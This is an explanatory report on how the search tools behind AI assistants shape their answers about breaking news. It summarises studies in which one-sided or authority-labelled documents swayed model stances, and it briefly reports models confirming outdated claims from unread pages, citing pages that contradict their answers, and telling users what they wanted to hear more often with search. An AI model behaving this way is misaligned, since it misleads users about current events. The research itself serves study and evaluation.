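# How the sources behind an AI assistant's search tool shape what it says about current events

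## How a search tool turns a news event into an answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, programs that learn to write by training on a very large body of text. That text ends at a date called the training cutoff, often months before the public can use the model. The model's trained-in knowledge, meaning what it can say from training alone, therefore includes nothing about this morning's events. To fill this gap, developers add a search tool, which sends the model's queries to a web index or a social platform and returns pages, posts or snippets (the few lines of text shown with a search result).

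Search makes a large difference to how accurately chatbots answer questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots on multiple-choice questions written from each day's BBC reporting. The models compared answered 89 to 97% of questions correctly with search on, and 51 to 61% with it off. Even the lower range is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, because a model can often tell from its training which option is plausible.

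Most of what an assistant says about a new event depends on what its search tool returns. The model's developer, the owner of the search index, the publishers and sometimes a social platform all influence those results. Suppose a ferry sank early this morning, and at noon a user asks an assistant how many people died and whether the operator had ignored a storm warning.

### From the question to the query

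On most systems, the model first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, search is optional unless the programmer requires it. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists when Claude searches, including for recent events, current prices and facts about people or organisations that might have changed. Claude answers questions about established facts directly. Google describes Gemini making a similar judgement. The developer sets the threshold for searching in training, and a programmer can shift it with standing instructions. The ferry question is clearly about a recent event, but "Is this ferry line safe?" is not, and a model might answer it from the operator's reputation a year ago.

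Next the model writes its queries, which are rarely the user's own words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a target named CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then run a narrower search based on the results. Queries can also include the user's approximate location and facts that ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations. OpenAI's example is a vegan looking for a restaurant, but two people who type the same question about the ferry could also get different searches.

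A query can also presuppose its answer, as "ferry ignored storm warning" does, which risks confirming a false claim. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. The model sent a single query, which included Chriss's name and searched only PayPal's own site. It got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Chriss was chief executive, citing an outdated company page.

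An assistant configured to save money retrieves less of the web, because providers charge for searches. Google charges programmers $14 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance, and Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison ten or more, and it lets programmers cap the number.

### What the backend can return

The queries go to a search backend, the index and ranking system that answers them. The index is a searchable store of pages collected by crawlers, which are programs that visit websites automatically. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* describes a crawler that visits billions of addresses a day and prioritizes relevant pages that are not yet in the index and pages that have probably changed. These priorities determine which pages, and which versions of them, the model can find. Microsoft's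 *Grounding at scale* says that if the crawler misses a page or returns to it too late, "retrieval can't recover the missing evidence later". If the crawler last visited a newspaper's live page on the ferry at eight o'clock, the index holds the eight o'clock death toll until the next visit.

Publishers can limit which pages a search tool draws on before any ranking takes place. Websites use a file named robots.txt to state which crawlers may collect their pages, and some news organisations, including the BBC, block AI companies' crawlers. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search has to allow OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Programmers can narrow the search further. OpenAI lets them allow or block up to 100 web domains, while xAI's *Web Search*, the guide to one of Grok's two search tools, gives a limit of five. The pages that remain and rank high enough to be returned are the source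 pool for the question.

Ranking used to depend mainly on matching words, but Microsoft's newer system works mostly by meaning. A model converts the query and every stored passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the system looks for passages whose vectors are close to the query's. Later stages sort and filter the candidates. The engineers acknowledge that this method can distinguish passages only by differences that the vectors preserve. If reports about the sinkings of two similar ferries have vectors that are close together, a search for today's sinking may also return reports of last year's.

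The system may then give the model a set of passages, each with a record of where it came from, rather than whole pages. This saves money, because developers pay for every word that a model processes. But the model could receive a paragraph with the operator's denial without the next one, in which the coastguard disputes it.

Index owners also make editorial decisions when they rank results, and they publish little about them. Microsoft sells its system to other companies as Web IQ, and advertises in *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises* that credible health sources rank above forums and blogs for health questions. Few people would object to that, but a similar rule for politics would require somebody to decide which outlets are credible. OpenAI says only that its ranking depends on "a number of factors" meant to help users find reliable and relevant information.

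### Reading, weighing and citing

Once results arrive, the model can answer from the snippets or open the pages. Walters and colleagues measured how often models do each, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and the text of drug labels. With OpenAI's own search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched, yet its accuracy on plain open questions was still 93.5%. But when the researchers gave seven model configurations identical search results, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened.

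The gap alone does not prove that reading helps, because models may skip the pages on particular kinds of question. A second test, on 50 claims about sport, comes closer. The open-weight model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, and never when the researchers pasted the same page into the prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still made 8 errors in 49 with the page pasted in, down from 16.

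Recent Claude models can also filter the search results at this point by writing and running a short program, so part of what the tool returned never enters the text the model works from.

The retrieved text can then conflict with what the model learned in training. Walters and colleagues asked three open-weight models to name a footballer's current club and measured how strongly each layer favoured the old club or the new one. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, its upper layers favoured the new club at first, before the last few switched to the old one. The prompts also stated the old club as fact, so the current page contradicted a false statement in the prompt as well as the model's memory. Far more often, models go along with what they read, and experiments with altered documents measure this effect directly.

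Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. A retrieved source is a page that the tool returned to the model, while a cited source is one that the answer shows to the user. OpenAI gives programmers both lists and notes that the list of retrieved sources is often longer. xAI's *Citations* makes the same distinction and says the full list includes pages that Grok examined and judged irrelevant. For Gemini, the response that Google documents contains the queries and the cited links, but no full list of results. An outside audit of on-screen answers therefore captures only cited sources and can miss other pages that shaped an answer. A cited page can also contradict the answer it is attached to. When models in the controlled tests gave outdated answers to open questions that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations, compared with 6 of 694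 for up-to-date answers.

### Which backend serves which assistant

Gemini uses Google Search. Microsoft's Copilot uses Web IQ, which draws on Bing's years of crawling. Anthropic does not name the search provider in its guide to Claude's search tool.

ChatGPT is the most complicated case. In April 2025 its head of product, Nick Turley, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google about "significant quality issues" with the search data ChatGPT was getting, which Fortune took to refer to Bing. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search engine and Google had declined, according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust Trial Reveals Google Rejected OpenAI Partnership*. OpenAI was also building its own index and aimed to answer 80% of queries from it, but Turley said in testimony that the Department of Justice reproduced that the company was "far, far earlier in the journey" than that.

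OpenAI now says that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers". OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a recipient of queries from business and university accounts. It also says that healthcare accounts do not use Bing for web search, so ChatGPT must have another way to search the web. Microsoft lists ChatGPT among the assistants that Web IQ powers. The backend can also depend on where a model runs. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft bases the web search tool for OpenAI's models on Bing. We may therefore learn little about the ChatGPT app from an experiment on a GPT model in Azure.

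*ChatGPT built its own search index* is the most detailed outside account. Rudzki wrote it for Peec AI, a company that sells monitoring of AI search results. He reports that for two months in 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers included a label for the origin of each result. He identifies one label, Labrador, as OpenAI's own index, with separate sections for news from the last day, the last week and earlier. He identifies the other three as outside scraping services, which he says copy results from Google. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Peec has an interest in telling clients that the old advice about Bing is obsolete, so the account is best treated as a lead that still needs checking. The share of news questions that goes to each provider is not public.

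Grok has two separate tools. Its web search tool searches the web and opens pages, and xAI does not name the index behind it. The other, which xAI's *X Search* describes, searches posts on X, the social platform formerly known as Twitter and a sister business of xAI. It offers four functions:

- keyword search, with results in order of "Top" or "Latest"
- search by meaning
- search for users by name or description
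- retrieval of a single post with its parent posts and replies

The model picks the function, the number of calls and the wording. Programmers can restrict a search to 20 accounts or exclude 20, and can set dates, but these limits do not apply when the model fetches a thread. The guide gives no formula for the "Top" ordering. This omission is significant for a fast-moving story because the order may determine which dozen posts Grok reads out of the many thousands about the ferry. In X's case, the developer, the index owner and the platform all belong to one corporate group, and posts reach the model without going through an outside publisher.

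### Accuracy, overlap and concentration

A simple formula separates the work of finding from the work of reading. Let r be the chance that the tool finds a right source, a the accuracy when it does, and b the accuracy when it does not. Then:

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose the model answers correctly 98% of the time when the tool finds a right source (a = 0.98) and 50% of the time when it doesn't (b = 0.5). If the tool finds a right source 90% of the time (r = 0.9), accuracy is 93.2%. If it does so 70% of the time (r = 0.7), accuracy is 83.6%, although the model reads just as well. At r = 0.7, perfect reading would add only 1.4 percentage points, while raising r to 0.9 would add 9.6.

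The high value for a is realistic for simple facts. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots almost always extracted the right answer once they had a right source, and that over 70% of errors came from retrieval. The value for b depends on the question format. One half is close to what the models in that study scored on multiple-choice questions without search, but in tests by Walters and colleagues, Luna answered only 23.3% of open-ended questions correctly without search. With b = 0.23, the same drop in r lowers accuracy from 90.5% to 75.5%. If the tool returns a plausible but wrong page, b can fall below the no-search score because the page can mislead the model. The value of r depends on the model as well as the search backend, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

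Source overlap is the number of sources two systems share, divided by the total number of different sources they use. If two systems cite ten sources each and have one in common, they cite 19 different sources between them, and the overlap is 1/19, or about 5%. With five in common, it is 5/15, or about 33%. Systems with low overlap can still draw on the same information, since different newspapers may print the same agency report.

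The concentration index is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market power. Here it is the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of citations. Shares of 50, 30 and 20% give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A single outlet with every citation gives 1, and ten outlets with equal shares give 0.1. The index measures dominance but does not measure quality, so a model that cites only one excellent newspaper scores the same as one that cites only a propaganda site.

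### Why breaking news is the hard case

The facts that Walters and colleagues used were new to the models but no longer changing. A footballer had changed clubs, and his Wikipedia page gave the new one. When a story is only a few hours old, few pages cover it and crawlers may not have reached the best of them, so r falls. The reading problem also changes, because a report can go out of date within hours. A report from eight o'clock may give four dead and one from noon may give eleven. A model that faithfully repeats the first report does what its developer asked but gives the wrong number. Its training covers only earlier ferry disasters, so b is poor too.

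The BBC test was easier than this. Its questions came from published BBC articles, so each had a definite answer in print, and search engines index the BBC well. Suzgun and colleagues say that less prominent outlets would probably yield worse results.

At noon, there may be no right answer available to the user's second question, whether the operator ignored a storm warning, so the formula cannot be applied. Researchers can still measure stance, the side an answer takes or leans toward, and whether it shifts with the sources. Data voids also appear here. These are questions that few reliable pages cover, so poor pages rank high because they have little competition. Investigators may need weeks to establish what the captain knew, but a blog or an anonymous account can publish a confident answer within minutes. Until the slower reporting arrives, that answer may be the closest match to the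 model's query.

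## Experiments that change the documents a model reads

An assistant that cites mostly conservative newspapers and gives conservative answers may be following its sources, or it may have picked up that leaning in training and written search queries that return matching pages. Counting citations cannot separate these explanations. Researchers can do so by asking the same question with different documents and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments put the documents directly into the prompt instead of using the search tool.

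### Arguments for one side, then the other

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reports a large test of this kind on contested questions. The test used 107 disputes in American public life from ProCon, Encyclopaedia Britannica's debate site, along with about a thousand human-written arguments for and against. The topics range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Most of the questions have no correct answer, so the experiment measures stance rather than accuracy.

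Models are sensitive to wording, so the researchers had a model rewrite each debate as a choice between two neutrally stated positions, and they required the answer A or B. They used three wordings, each in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. Each question came with one of four kinds of reading:

- no arguments at all, as a baseline
- arguments from one side only
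- three arguments for one side and one for the other
- equal numbers from both sides

They asked every version 15 times, which came to 105,930 prompts per model. They ran the full test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To save money, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues that had strongly divided the first five models. Developers have since replaced all nine with newer models.

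Some of the shifts were nearly total. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal in 100% of answers after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it in 97.2% after reading only arguments against. When the arguments were mixed three to one, it sided with the majority in 93.3% of answers if most favoured removal and in 59.4% if most opposed it.

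A single dissenting argument could also undo the effect of the rest. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in every answer when it read only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had issues on which a single argument shifted the stance by more than 50%.

To rank the models, Triedman and Shmatikov give each a score from 0 to 100 for what they call open-mindedness. They do not mean it as praise, since the same number measures how easily somebody could manipulate the model. For each issue:

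score = 100 × (sum of weight × change in share) / 9

The sum covers only the sets of arguments that flip the model's most common answer. Each set adds the change in share from the baseline, multiplied by a weight of 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced set. If support for a position falls from 67% to 14% after a three-to-one mix against it, that set adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06.

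On the full test, average scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten disputed issues, they ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3, which was 39% above the median. The score can rank models, but it is a poor measure of how far their answers move, because it can stay low even when they move a lot. Haiku's answers on statues followed the one-sided arguments almost completely, but score only about 7 or 15 points, depending on which side of the even split counts as the starting position (and excluding the balanced sets). A model that drops from 100% support to 55% scores zero because its majority never flips.

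Models' answers did not always shift with the arguments they read. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the baseline answers took the same side, and each of the five fully tested models had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not shift its answers. A few shifts went against the arguments, as when Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. The arguments that shifted Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had almost nothing in common with those that shifted other models' answers.

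When asked about gun control with no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side 83.3% of the time. When the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones, the refusals disappeared. A search tool routinely adds other people's arguments to the prompt, so testing the model without search could badly overestimate how often it will stay neutral with search.

### The same claim under a different name

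Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of authority because they never compare the same argument with and without a respected name attached. Other researchers have varied only the name.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Since the facts and sources were invented, the models could not have learned the right answer in training. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private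 individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this order. When the models read two copies of a table from a social media user and one conflicting table from a government agency, they all switched to the social media version. Whether the copies came from two users or one made little difference. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy, the models stayed with the government's version. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order.

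This result is worrying for news, where many outlets reprint the same agency report. In the ferry example, a ministry's mistaken statement could outweigh a passenger's accurate post, and a dozen posts copied from one another could outweigh a correct statement from the ministry. However, the experiment used bare tables and forced choices, and the models could not reason before answering.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested newer models with free-form answers. They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a different answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of the correct answers. The exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro, at 0.6%. The researchers could not read roughly a fifth of Gemini's answers, but even if the note had overturned all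 of those, Gemini's rate would still have been the lowest.

The same wrong answer had little effect on GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20 when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Developers have trained models not to agree with users too readily, but that training evidently does not extend to sources. The five open-weight models in the experiment followed a note more often the more authoritative it sounded. Real web pages seldom carry labels such as "the verified source", but news reports often use phrases such as "officials confirmed".

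A model that ignored authority would avoid the harms of deference but also lose its benefits. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that an endorsement from a higher-ranking expert helped models more when it was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. On medical exam questions, a misleading endorsement lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 percentage points when the endorser had the lowest level of expertise and by 35.6 when the endorser had the highest.

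### True documents, one-sided answers

In all these tests the researchers chose exactly what the model read. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a retriever instead. They wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and built a store of about 52,000 documents, from which the retriever picked five for each question. They then added documents that were factually correct but argued for only one side.

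A separate model judged whether each answer supported a position (+1), opposed it (−1) or stayed neutral (0), and the stance score is the average. A score of +0.37 therefore means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. With nothing added, the score was +0.04. The scores moved steadily as the share of added documents grew:

| Added documents, as a share of debate documents on the topic | Score when they support the position | Score when they oppose it |
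|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

These results came from Claude Opus 4.8. At the highest share, the answers of four models from other developers shifted in the same directions, though Gemma-4-31B's barely changed when the added documents opposed the position. The shares in the table understate how much of what the model read was one-sided. At 18.9%, the shift came from about a third of the documents the model received, an average of 1.7 out of five when the added documents supported the position and 1.4 when they opposed it.

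Fact-checking would not have revealed the problem, which is that the model never received some of the available arguments. Two people examined 252 of the 588 added documents and found that all of them made verifiable claims backed by their sources. A fact-checker that tests claims one at a time would find no errors, and the answer would also pass a test of whether it matches its sources. To detect the problem, an evaluator would have to compare the retrieved documents with the range of available arguments, a step that accuracy benchmarks do not include.

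The remedy also changes which documents the model reads. A small classifier labels the retrieved documents by stance, and the system passes on two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from each side. With this in place, none of the eight scores differed clearly from zero. The instruction alone did much less, since a model cannot weigh evidence it has not seen. At the highest share, it moved the scores only from +0.373 to +0.256 and from −0.325 to −0.291.

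Choosing documents for variety did not reliably solve the problem either, since documents can make different arguments for the same side. A standard method that avoids near-duplicates selected fewer of the added documents than stance balancing did, but when those documents opposed the position, it left a larger skew (−0.148, against +0.038 for balancing without the instruction).

Balancing did not visibly harm answers when no documents had been added. An automatic judge rated them almost equally accurate with and without balancing, and rated the balanced answers higher for covering the arguments, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 4.0. But a two-against-two split makes sense only when both sides have a real case. It would create a false balance on whether a vaccine causes autism, so somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. Yang and colleagues tested only English questions that they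 had already classed as controversial, using one retriever and added documents that a model had written.

### When trained-in knowledge wins

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by sticking to what they learned in training despite having good evidence. In controlled tests by Walters and colleagues on facts that had recently changed, one model answered without opening a page in 2.6% of episodes and another did so in 76.0%, although both received identical search results. Among the open-weight models, answers about athletes' clubs were out of date 20.2% of the time when they came from snippets alone, and 2.1% of the time when the model cited a page it had opened.

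Outdated search results could also be a cause, alongside the model's memory. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet still gave the old club, and for 72%, at least one gave the new club. In many cases the model probably received both, and the old club matched its training. Conflicting snippets are a different problem from ignoring the evidence, and a fresher search index would partly fix it.

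Pasting the current page into the prompt removes the conflict between snippets, and it nearly eliminated the errors of two of the three models tested. The third, qwen3-8b, still endorsed outdated claims in 8 of 49 cases with the correct page in the prompt, but in only 1 of 50 with no evidence. The test allowed the answer "cannot verify", so a likely explanation is that the page made the model more likely to give a definite answer, as arguments did for Claude Opus 4, and that it sometimes chose the wrong club.

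Some failures may come less from memory than from losing track of the question. In another test, each model had to find one outdated line in a list of facts about a person or product. Repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures.

Even so, search helped every model in these tests. It raised accuracy on yes-or-no claims by between 27 and 42 percentage points, in line with the large gains on BBC news questions. The gain nearly vanishes on everyday questions. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected about 3,000 questions that people had really put to chatbots, and compared answers with search on and off. An automatic fact-checker scored the share of claims that held up in answers to factual questions:

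| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. These results most likely differ from those of Walters and colleagues because of the questions. Walters and colleagues chose facts that had changed after the models were trained, while the *WILDSEEK* questions, which people wrote between 2023 and 2025, were often about things that rarely change, such as which foods are high in protein. Search can add little accuracy when a model already answers correctly without it.

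Ceron and colleagues also checked whether answers assumed American laws, institutions or norms when the user had given no hint of a country. The pooled rate rose from 9.13% without search to 13.13% with it, although Gemini's answers became significantly less US-centred. An index full of American pages could explain the overall rise, but the study did not test this. Ceron and colleagues tested statistically only for improvements, so it is unclear whether the rise was more than chance. The pooled figures also need care because the same table shows the rate at which models told users what they wanted to hear doubling with search, while the text describes an improvement.

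### Changing sides within a conversation

When a user asks a follow-up question, a model may search again and read different pages. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, tested this with 1,180 conversations of about 15 questions each, on subjects such as nutrition and gene editing. For each question, the model wrote a search query and the researchers' own system fetched the top 20 pages from Google. Another model labelled the stance of each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed stance about twice per conversation, Llama-4-Maverick between five and six times, and GPT-4o-mini about nine times.

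Models that kept citing the same sources also changed sides more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Ratnakar and Raghavendra infer that a narrow range of sources makes a model defer to the wording of each question. Their data do not establish this, because they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways, and never varied the range of sources while holding everything else constant.

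The measure of stance is also doubtful. The judge's instructions define an answer as "supportive" if it agrees with the premise of the question. A model that always says coffee is good for the heart would count as supportive when the user asks why coffee protects the heart, and as critical when the user asks why coffee damages it, so the counts of stance changes may be too high. The ranking of the three models is more credible, since all three faced the same questions and the same judge.

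### From supplied documents to live search

The experiments by Triedman and Shmatikov and by Yang and colleagues leave little doubt that documents can change a model's stance. When a model has no firm starting view on a contested question, a one-sided set of documents can almost completely determine its answer, and even a minority of one-sided documents can tilt it. Models that start with a firm view often shift less, and occasionally not at all. How far these results apply to a commercial assistant is harder to judge, because the assistant selects the documents it reads.

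The effect is probably smaller in real products. A live search on a well-covered dispute will usually return more than one side, and in *MILLSTONE* a single opposing argument could reverse the result. An assistant can also search again if its first search finds too little. Triedman and Shmatikov did not let the model set out both positions and choose neither, as many assistants would. Yang and colleagues allowed neutral answers but told the model to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse just because the evidence was limited. A model that reads only snippets may also never see most of the argument on a page.

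Other differences suggest that answers about current events may be easier to sway than those in the experiment. The debates on ProCon are old and famous, so the models had met them in training and often had a view, but they would have none about a ferry that sank this morning. The researchers also took care to ask neutral questions, whereas a user's slanted question can shape both the search query and the answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that even cosmetic differences between queries with the same meaning led Google's AI search products to retrieve different sources and write different text.

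Experiments that supply the documents leave out the influence of the search tool itself. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, gives every model the same search engine because results depend so heavily on which one a model uses. Commercial products use different search engines. On the factual questions in *WILDSEEK*, GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different websites, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude, although GPT-5.4 also had the largest share of sources with a high credibility rating. If a product relies on a small set of sources that lean one way, everyone who asks can get answers with the same lean, and no single answer will look unusual.

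Outside researchers cannot replace the search index behind ChatGPT or Gemini to measure directly how sources shape the answers. They can switch search off where the developer allows it, or compare products that use different search tools, but those products usually use different models too.

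## Six chatbots questioned on each day's BBC news

Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked commercial chatbots about events from the previous few hours and traced where the wrong answers came from.

The questions came from each day's top 15 articles on six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translations of a single English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Each question asked for one detail, such as a figure, a place or a date, and offered five options. The wrong options were likely mistakes, such as a nearby number or another person's statement. Six chatbots from four companies answered every question in the language of the article, with search on, giving 12,600 answers.

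The researchers sent the questions through the companies' interfaces for programmers. The results may therefore differ from what people see in the apps.

### Accuracy with and without options

| Model | All services | Hindi only | Free answers (one day) | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 78–79% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 79% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 82–86% | 4.1% |
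| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 75–77% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 65–66% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 45–47% | 0.0% |

Four of the six models scored above 90% on news that was only hours old. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built on weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search scored about 60% when it launched in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The two tests' questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is large.

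Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it had also written the questions. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that this gave it an advantage of at most about one percentage point, which is more than its lead over Grok 4. They point out that OpenAI, whose chatbot has the most users, had the least accurate of the leading models. However, they tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test began. Developers have since released successors to all six models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer ones. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how these systems fail than for estimating their current error rates.

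The answer options made the questions easier. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked another day's questions twice, once with options and once without. Three AI models graded the free answers and accepted paraphrases and close rounding. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70 and 71% without them. Some of that drop may have come from honest replies, because the graders counted "I could not find" as wrong. The drop also varied by language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic, but that figure is based on only 25 questions.

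In *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, the study's web page, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues report that Claude came second on multiple-choice questions and fourth in free answers. This does not quite match Suzgun and colleagues' statement that the models ranked the same in both formats. Gemini 3 Pro's first place in free answers is also uncertain, since its results cover only 100 of the 150 questions.

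Even the free-response questions each tested only one detail, and studies that grade everything in an answer find more faults. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded answers in 14 languages and found misrepresented news in every language and on every assistant.

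### What search contributed

When search was turned off, accuracy on the US & Canada questions fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4. Grok 4 went from getting an average of 0.8 of the 25 daily questions wrong to 12.2. It dropped from the best model to one of the worst, so its lead depended on what it found through search.

This comparison is the study's strongest evidence about cause, because the researchers changed only the search setting for the same model and questions. It shows that search produced much of the accuracy, but not which sources were responsible. Without search, the models could still draw on their training, because many of the day's stories were new developments in older ones.

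### Where the errors came from

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same topic, with different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right source.

A further 9.2% were formatting errors, which have little to do with news. For example, GPT-5 was asked which government department housed India's foreign intelligence service. It submitted option A, then explained that the answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D. In 8.2%, the chatbot relied on its own reasoning instead of the evidence. One question asked when a town councillor in British Columbia learned that his wife had survived a school shooting. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 15:30 from the length of the lockdown, but the BBC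 had reported that he waited until after 17:00. Such errors made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's total and less than 10% of every other model's.

These percentages are approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and in the 9.4% of cases where all three disagreed, a fixed order of priority decided the result. A failure to find the right page can also come from the model rather than the search backend.

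### Seven per cent or ten?

On 9 February, the researchers asked GPT-5 in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners were Indian. The options were 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15%. That day's BBC Hindi article said 7%, while English-language maritime sources say 10 to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%. It cited an English-language industry portal, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

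GPT-5 accurately reported the figure in its source, but the researchers scored the answer as wrong because the BBC gave a different one. The question did not mention the BBC or specify a year, and the two figures may differ in date or in who counts as a mariner. Suzgun and colleagues did not establish which figure was better. A chatbot's answer had to match the BBC's to be scored as right, whether or not the BBC's was the best one available. The chatbot did not have to cite the BBC. In the formula for accuracy, r (the chance of finding a right source) therefore becomes the chance of finding one that agrees with the BBC.

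The BBC's figure may not always have been the best. It reported that 125 million people watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, and this was the official answer. Gemini 3 Pro found reports that the game as a whole averaged 124.9 million viewers, so the BBC's figure may describe the game instead of the show. For the show itself, Gemini found figures of 128.2 million from the ratings company Nielsen and 135 million from several smaller outlets. It chose 135 million, which was one of the options but was also doubtful.

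In other cases the chatbot clearly did worse. BBC Arabic reported that authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 cited two reports of 50,000, which was probably an earlier count, and chose 10,000 because 50,000 was not among the options. The flood is a real example of the problem with the ferry's early death toll.

Suzgun and colleagues do not say how many of the 490 errors in this category resemble the Super Bowl question and how many resemble the Moroccan one. If many of the other sources were as good as the BBC, the chatbots' real error rate was lower than reported.

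### The gap in Hindi

The six chatbots together answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% in the other five languages. Each chatbot did worst in Hindi. The gap remains without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model. Stanford HAI puts the error rate for the remaining chatbots at about 16% in Hindi and 5 to 8% in the other languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of English, so there was no general penalty for asking in a language other than English.

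Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to search, because the models read and write Hindi fluently. Their results with search off support this. Without search, GPT-5 scored close to 60% on both the English and the Hindi questions. Search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. If the model's Hindi were the main problem, it should have scored lower in Hindi even without search.

The choice of stories also explains part of the gap, because BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which chatbots handle less well in any language. Comparing only stories on the same topic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines take location into account, so the same Hindi question might return more Hindi pages if it were sent from Delhi.

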